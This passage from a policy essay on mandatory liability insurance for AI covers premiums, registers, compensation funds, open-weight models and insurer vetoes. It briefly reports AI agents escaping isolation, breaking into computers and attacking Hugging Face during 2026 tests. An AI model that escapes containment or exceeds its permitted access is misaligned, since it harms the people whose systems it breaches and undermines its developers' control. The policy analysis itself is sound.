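Honest customers would bear some of the cost. The insurer would expect to pay $140,000 a year in claims for a firm that hid the change and to recover $28,000, leaving $112,000. That firm's premium allowed only $70,000 for claims, so the insurer would be $42,000 short. If one customer in 20 hid a change, the insurer would need an extra $2,100 from each customer, or about 2 percent of the premium. That seems a reasonable price for protecting the neighbors, although it would be higher if hiding changes became common.

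The insurer could discourage hidden changes by penalizing them before anyone is hurt. Suppose its checks catch half of them, and the policy makes a firm that is caught pay three times the $70,000 premium it avoided, or $210,000. The firm then expects to pay $105,000 for trying to save $70,000. The insurer has a strong reason to run these checks, because it can no longer avoid paying a claim by finding the mismatch afterward.

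The right to recover works much better against a frontier developer. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion hides a change that raises the yearly chance of a $2 billion claim from 1 percent to 2 percent. It saves $20 million a year if its premium would have risen only by the increase in expected claims. But it can afford to repay the whole $2 billion, so its expected loss is $40 million a year.

A firm might try to avoid repaying by making sure it never finds out what its agent is running. The *Insurance Act 2015*, in its section on fair presentation, treats people as knowing something if they suspected it and would have found out had they not deliberately avoided checking. A similar rule would let the insurer recover the money from the dishwasher firm if its manager noticed the agent's answers getting worse in June and told her staff to stop running the monthly test.

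## How would a government make sure that cover is in force?

A policy that pays the neighbor whichever model was running doesn't help her if the dishwasher firm never bought one or stopped paying for it. Car insurance shows how common this could be. Nearly every American state requires it, yet 15.4 percent of drivers had none in 2023, according to the Insurance Research Council's *One in Three Drivers are Either Uninsured or Underinsured in the U.S* (2025). The rate ranged from 5.7 percent in Maine to 28.2 percent in Mississippi. Nationally, one in three drivers had either no insurance or too little.

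These figures are a poor guide to frontier developers, because a regulator could watch five companies closely. They are probably a better guide to deployers. If 100,000 businesses had to insure their chatbots and broke the law as often as drivers do, about 15,000 would have no cover. The council's president presumes that insurance has become less affordable. If so, a scheme whose premiums start high could also leave many businesses uninsured.

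### Proof before the act

California makes companies prove that they can pay for accidents before they test self-driving cars on public roads. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted its latest rules on April 28, 2026, as Insurance Journal's *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs* (2026) reports. Under the California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company must show that it could pay $5 million in damages, using an insurance policy, a surety bond or a certificate of self-insurance. The DMV then issues a two-year permit, but the company can't run its test cars while its proof isn't in effect. If it uses an insurance policy, it must keep a copy of the proof in every car.

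The company must also tell the DMV which software version each car has. For tests with a driver on board, the rules' examples of changes that require a revised application include new cars and new drivers, but not new software. The company's financial proof covers its operation of self-driving cars in general, so it still applies after a software update. This is close to Weil's idea of insuring developers instead of models.

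An AI law should be stricter about self-insurance, which has the same drawback as a captive.

Ports turn away uninsured oil tankers, so someone other than the government checks that they have cover. Some companies could play a similar role for AI. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper on the governance of downloadable models, points out that hardware is physical, which allows kinds of enforcement that don't work on software. A cloud company could ask for an insurance certificate before it started a large training run. A model supplier could ask the dishwasher firm for one before letting its agent issue refunds. According to CSIS, businesses already routinely refuse to work with suppliers who can't prove they have insurance.

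A developer that owns its data centers would be inspecting its own insurance certificate, which would make the check weaker, so the government would have to send an inspector.

### Registers, cancellation and penalties

A public register could show whether a firm still has cover, whereas a certificate shows only that it had cover on the day the insurer issued it. Each entry would need the firm's legal name, its insurer, the limit, the dates and the activities covered, but not the names of models, which would soon be out of date. After the flood, the neighbor could look up the dishwasher firm's insurer without asking the firm. But she would have to know whose agent gave the advice, and an agent that breaks into a stranger's computer carries no identifier that the victim could look up.

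Insurers should keep the register current, since a firm that has stopped paying has no reason to report it. They should also have to warn the regulator before they cancel a policy. The federal form for trucking companies requires 30 days' notice to the regulator for carriers that must register with it. Someone hurt during the notice period is still covered, and the regulator has time to find out whether the firm has a new policy.

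Uninsured driving in Britain shows how hard it is to set the right penalty. The fine is £300, and the Motor Insurers' Bureau (MIB), which compensates victims of uninsured drivers, wants to raise it to £1,200. In MIB's *Three in four Brits back harsher penalties to end £1bn scourge*, 78 percent of adults surveyed said the present fine was too low to deter people. Police can also seize the car. They seized almost 160,000 in 2025, the most in 17 years, but people still drive about 300,000 uninsured cars each day, according to *Record number of uninsured cars seized in the UK* (2026), an article from CILT UK, a professional body for transport.

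Suppose the dishwasher firm cares only about money and would save its $20,000 premium by going uninsured. If it has a 5 percent chance of being caught each year, the fine has to exceed $400,000 to deter it. If its model supplier checks the register automatically and the chance rises to 80 percent, a fine of just over $25,000 is enough. Better checking is therefore a good substitute for fines that could ruin a small business. A frontier developer would save perhaps $200 million a year, so even a fine it was certain to pay would have to exceed that amount. Ordering it to stop training or selling its models would be simpler.

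### Paying the victims of uninsured firms

Some firms will go without cover even though the law requires it. The UK's Motor Insurers' Bureau (MIB) pays people hurt by uninsured and hit-and-run drivers. The money comes from a levy on insurers, who pass the cost on to drivers who buy insurance.

A similar fund for AI could be affordable for deployers. Suppose 100,000 businesses each have a 4 percent chance a year of causing a $400,000 flood, and 15,000 of them are uninsured. Those 15,000 would cause an average of $240 million of damage a year. If the fund paid for all of it and recovered nothing, the other 85,000 businesses would each pay about $2,800 a year on top of a $20,000 premium, an increase of 14 percent. The fund should try to recover the money from the firms responsible.

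The compensation fund should also cover harm caused by an AI agent whose operator can't be identified, as in a hit-and-run. Such cases may be more common with AI than on the roads, and the fund might be the only source of compensation.

A levy would be a much heavier burden on frontier developers. If one of five had no insurance and caused a $2 billion loss, the other four would each have to pay $500 million. It makes more sense to stop an uninsured developer from operating than to rely on a levy to pay its victims.

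A national compensation fund can't replace the insurance, either. Trout expects such funds to produce the worst moral hazard of any kind of insurance. His example is America's Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, whose main income is a fixed tax on each barrel of oil, so a careful company pays the same rate as a careless one. He thinks a national fund is reasonable only alongside strict regulation.

### Which act should require proof of cover?

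A car needs insurance when it goes on the road, but an AI model has no equivalent single moment at which to require cover. Each of the obvious choices would leave some harm uninsured.

| Act that requires cover | Who could check | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training an advanced model | Cloud companies and government inspectors | Firms that use or modify a model they didn't train |
| Internal use, including tests | Government inspectors | Copies that other people run |
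| Public release | The regulator, before launch | Internal tests, and models sold privately to a few customers |
| Sale of access | Business customers, who could consult the register | Free downloads, and the developer's own use |
| Use by a business | Model suppliers | Private individuals, and firms that run a downloaded model themselves |

A duty to insure AI systems during training would have applied to the developers whose tests led to the break-ins of July 2026, but only if it required cover to continue after training ended.

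California's rules for self-driving cars suggest one way to choose when to require proof of cover. They define testing as operation on public roads, and a company must first try its cars under controlled conditions. The state therefore asks for proof when strangers could get hurt, and DMV rules require similar proof again when the company deploys its cars commercially. For AI, the nearest equivalent to driving on public roads would be connecting a model to outside networks. But OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated when they attacked Hugging Face, so a duty that began only when the company decided to connect them would have begun too late.

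For frontier developers, I think the duty should start before a large training run and continue while the company tests, uses or sells the model. There are few such runs, they need a lot of hardware, and the developer plans them months ahead. For the dishwasher firm, the duty should start when it begins using an agent, and its supplier should check the register. The regulator would need a separate way to find businesses that run downloaded models on their own machines.

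### Copies that nobody can recall

After a developer publishes a model's weights, thousands of people may still be running copies when the developer's insurance ends. The law could require the developer to buy several years of cover before publishing. At $20 million a year for ten years, the developer would have to pay $200 million in advance, less a discount for paying early. That would end the free release of some models. The price may be reasonable for a model that can break into hospital networks, but not for one that helps children with spelling. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a 2025 proposal by Wong, of the R Street Institute, to give developers of lower-risk open models, such as educational tools, broad protection from liability.

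Insurance also does little where the developer isn't liable. The European Union's product liability directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The directive applies in full when a company distributes an open model as part of a commercial offering or builds it into a product that earns money. A mandatory policy would therefore pay nothing under the directive if a hobbyist's free model caused the harm.

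*The Open-Weight Paradox* would make the businesses around an open model, including commercial distributors, cloud providers, hosting platforms and companies that sell fine-tuning, liable for foreseeable harm that results from defective or missing safeguards. These businesses are easier to find than the people who download a model, so a government could also require them to insure. Hugging Face would then need cover for models that strangers upload to its site, which might lead it to remove any that it couldn't afford to check. Someone who already has a copy of a model could still run it at home without dealing with any of these businesses. If that person couldn't pay for the harm it caused, compensation would have to come from a victims' fund.

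Insurance for modified copies is easier to enforce when a company sells them. California counts anyone who installs self-driving technology in a vehicle as a manufacturer, even if another company built the vehicle. An AI law could likewise make a company that fine-tunes an open model and sells the result buy its own insurance. The size of the modification shouldn't matter much, since a small amount of training can remove a model's safeguards.

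A government could forbid businesses in its country to buy access from any developer that isn't on the register, including a foreign one, just as a port can turn away an uninsured tanker wherever its owner lives. Local courts would also need jurisdiction over the developer's insurer. For self-driving tests, the 2024 text of the California Code of Regulations' *Instrument of Insurance* accepts insurers licensed in the state and certain "surplus lines" insurers, which cover unusual risks without a full state license.

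This would work fairly well for a foreign company that wants American or European customers. But unlike a tanker, which has to dock to do business, an agent can do damage from anywhere, so this would do nothing about a company that has no customers in America or Europe but whose agents break into computers there.

### When a developer loses its cover

Suppose an insurer discovers that a frontier developer has weakened its containment, raising the yearly chance of a $2 billion claim from 1 percent to 20 percent. The insurer wants to cancel the policy. If cover ended immediately, the law would force the developer to switch off a model that millions of people use, and businesses such as the dishwasher firm would lose their agents with no time to find replacements.

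A 90-day notice period would prevent this, but the insurer would collect about $49 million in premiums over the 90 days and expect to pay about $99 million in claims. Insurers would charge all developers more in advance to allow for such cases, or refuse to cover them at all.

The law could reduce the disruption to customers by stopping some of the developer's activities sooner than others. The regulator could halt new training runs and risky tests as soon as it received the notice, since few customers depend on them. The existing service would continue under the old policy for 90 days. The developer could not take new customers after day 30, and if it hadn't found a new insurer by day 60, it would have to help existing customers move to another supplier.

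A large developer might gamble that no government would switch off a model that hospitals and banks rely on. The more users the model had, the safer that bet would be. A regulator therefore needs an option between requiring full cover and shutting the model down, or developers won't believe its threat.

### Would insurers hold a veto over AI development?

If developers can't operate without insurance, insurers can stop them by refusing to sell it. CSIS calls the insurance industry "the regulator no one elected" and finds this uncomfortable, because insurers don't have to consider the public interest, only their own losses. State regulators check that insurers can pay claims and that they treat consumers properly, but generally don't tell them which risks to insure.

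CSIS worries that legislation may come too late or not at all, but it also gives the best evidence that insurers can influence companies without it. Congress debated cybersecurity from the mid-1990s into the 2020s and passed only narrow laws, so insurers' requirements did more than legislation to determine what companies did. But this example is less reassuring if Schwarcz and Wolff are right that those requirements achieved little.

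If a developer has to slow down or change direction because it can't afford the premium, Weil says, "that is the system working". He argues that an industry that raises tens of billions of dollars for computing can pay premiums in proportion to its risks, and that a project that can't cover the cost of its own risks probably shouldn't go ahead.

This is a good argument if the premium mostly reflects expected harm, but frontier developers' premiums may not. Suppose a new model would benefit society by $150 million a year, all of which the developer would earn, and has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $2 billion loss. The expected harm is $20 million a year. Using the earlier figures, the insurer would add $20 million for expenses, $100 million for capital and $60 million for uncertainty. The resulting $200 million premium would stop the project. Without the charge for uncertainty,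 the premium would be $140 million and the project could go ahead. Weil would answer that the developer can lower that charge by letting outsiders examine its systems. That is partly true, but some of the uncertainty is about the technology itself, and one company's openness won't remove it.

His reply also concerns price, but insurers may refuse to sell at any price for reasons unrelated to the developer's conduct. CSIS reports that tanker owners lost their war-risk liability cover for the Strait of Hormuz on March 5, 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran. Careful owners lost it along with careless ones. An AI developer could lose its cover because a competitor had an accident, or because hurricanes had left reinsurers short of money.

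Trout says that halting AI development entirely for lack of insurance would be a "pyrrhic victory". People who want a pause might disagree, but a legislature that wants one should vote for it, not get it by accident from a shortage of reinsurance. A mandate could require insurers to explain each refusal to the regulator in writing. The regulator could then distinguish developers that insurers consider dangerous from those they lack the capacity to cover.

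Insurers might also use their influence to weaken liability law, since they would save money if developers owed less. Trout doubts this would be a large problem, citing a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s that found surprisingly little evidence of insurers' influence. He is more concerned that successful private regulation could discourage governments from building their own expertise in AI. The regulator would need that expertise to judge whether an insurer's reasons for refusing were sound.

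### If no insurer will offer cover

Many American states have an assigned-risk pool for drivers whom insurers keep rejecting. The state divides these drivers among the insurers that do business there, and the drivers usually pay more for cover. A similar pool could work for the dishwasher firm, whose $1 million policy wouldn't threaten any insurer.

A $2 billion policy is too large to assign to one company, so Trout suggests a joint underwriting association, in which many insurers share a risk that none wants to take alone. He compares this to how American Nuclear Insurers began. If 40 insurers each took $50 million, the most that specialist insurers now offer one customer, they could cover one developer. Covering five developers would expose each insurer to $250 million, and some might stop selling related insurance in the country to avoid that exposure.

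The developers' mutual that Trout prefers would return any surplus to its members. The members could also lend it engineers, as nuclear companies have done, which would help with the shortage of people who understand frontier models. But they would have to agree on rules for inspecting one another, which could take years.

The government could sell temporary cover in the meantime, which would give the regulator an alternative to closure when a large developer lost its policy. The cover would need a firm end date, since the terrorism insurance program that Congress created as a temporary measure in 2002 is still running. It should also cost more than private insurance, so that developers switch to a private insurer as soon as they can.

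None of these remedies should be open to every developer. If a pool had to insure a developer that private insurers had rejected as dangerous, the mandate would no longer restrain the companies it was most needed for. The pool could use the written refusals to identify developers that were turned away because insurers lacked capacity. It could accept those developers and require the others to fix their problems first.

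All of this could still help large developers at the expense of small ones. A $200 million premium is 0.4 percent of the value of a $50 billion developer, but 40 percent of the value of a $500 million startup. Trout suggests that if the mandate included smaller developers, the required cover could rise with a company's level of activity. But a startup with few customers might train a very dangerous model. Tying the requirement to the model's capabilities, as Weil proposes, would spare most startups but heavily burden the few that were catching up with the leading developers.

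A mutual could make this worse, because the leading developers would decide whether to insure a new competitor and how much to charge it. The law could require the mutual to admit any developer that met its published safety standards, and let a rejected developer appeal to the regulator. The law would also have to stop members from setting an entry fee that only they could afford.
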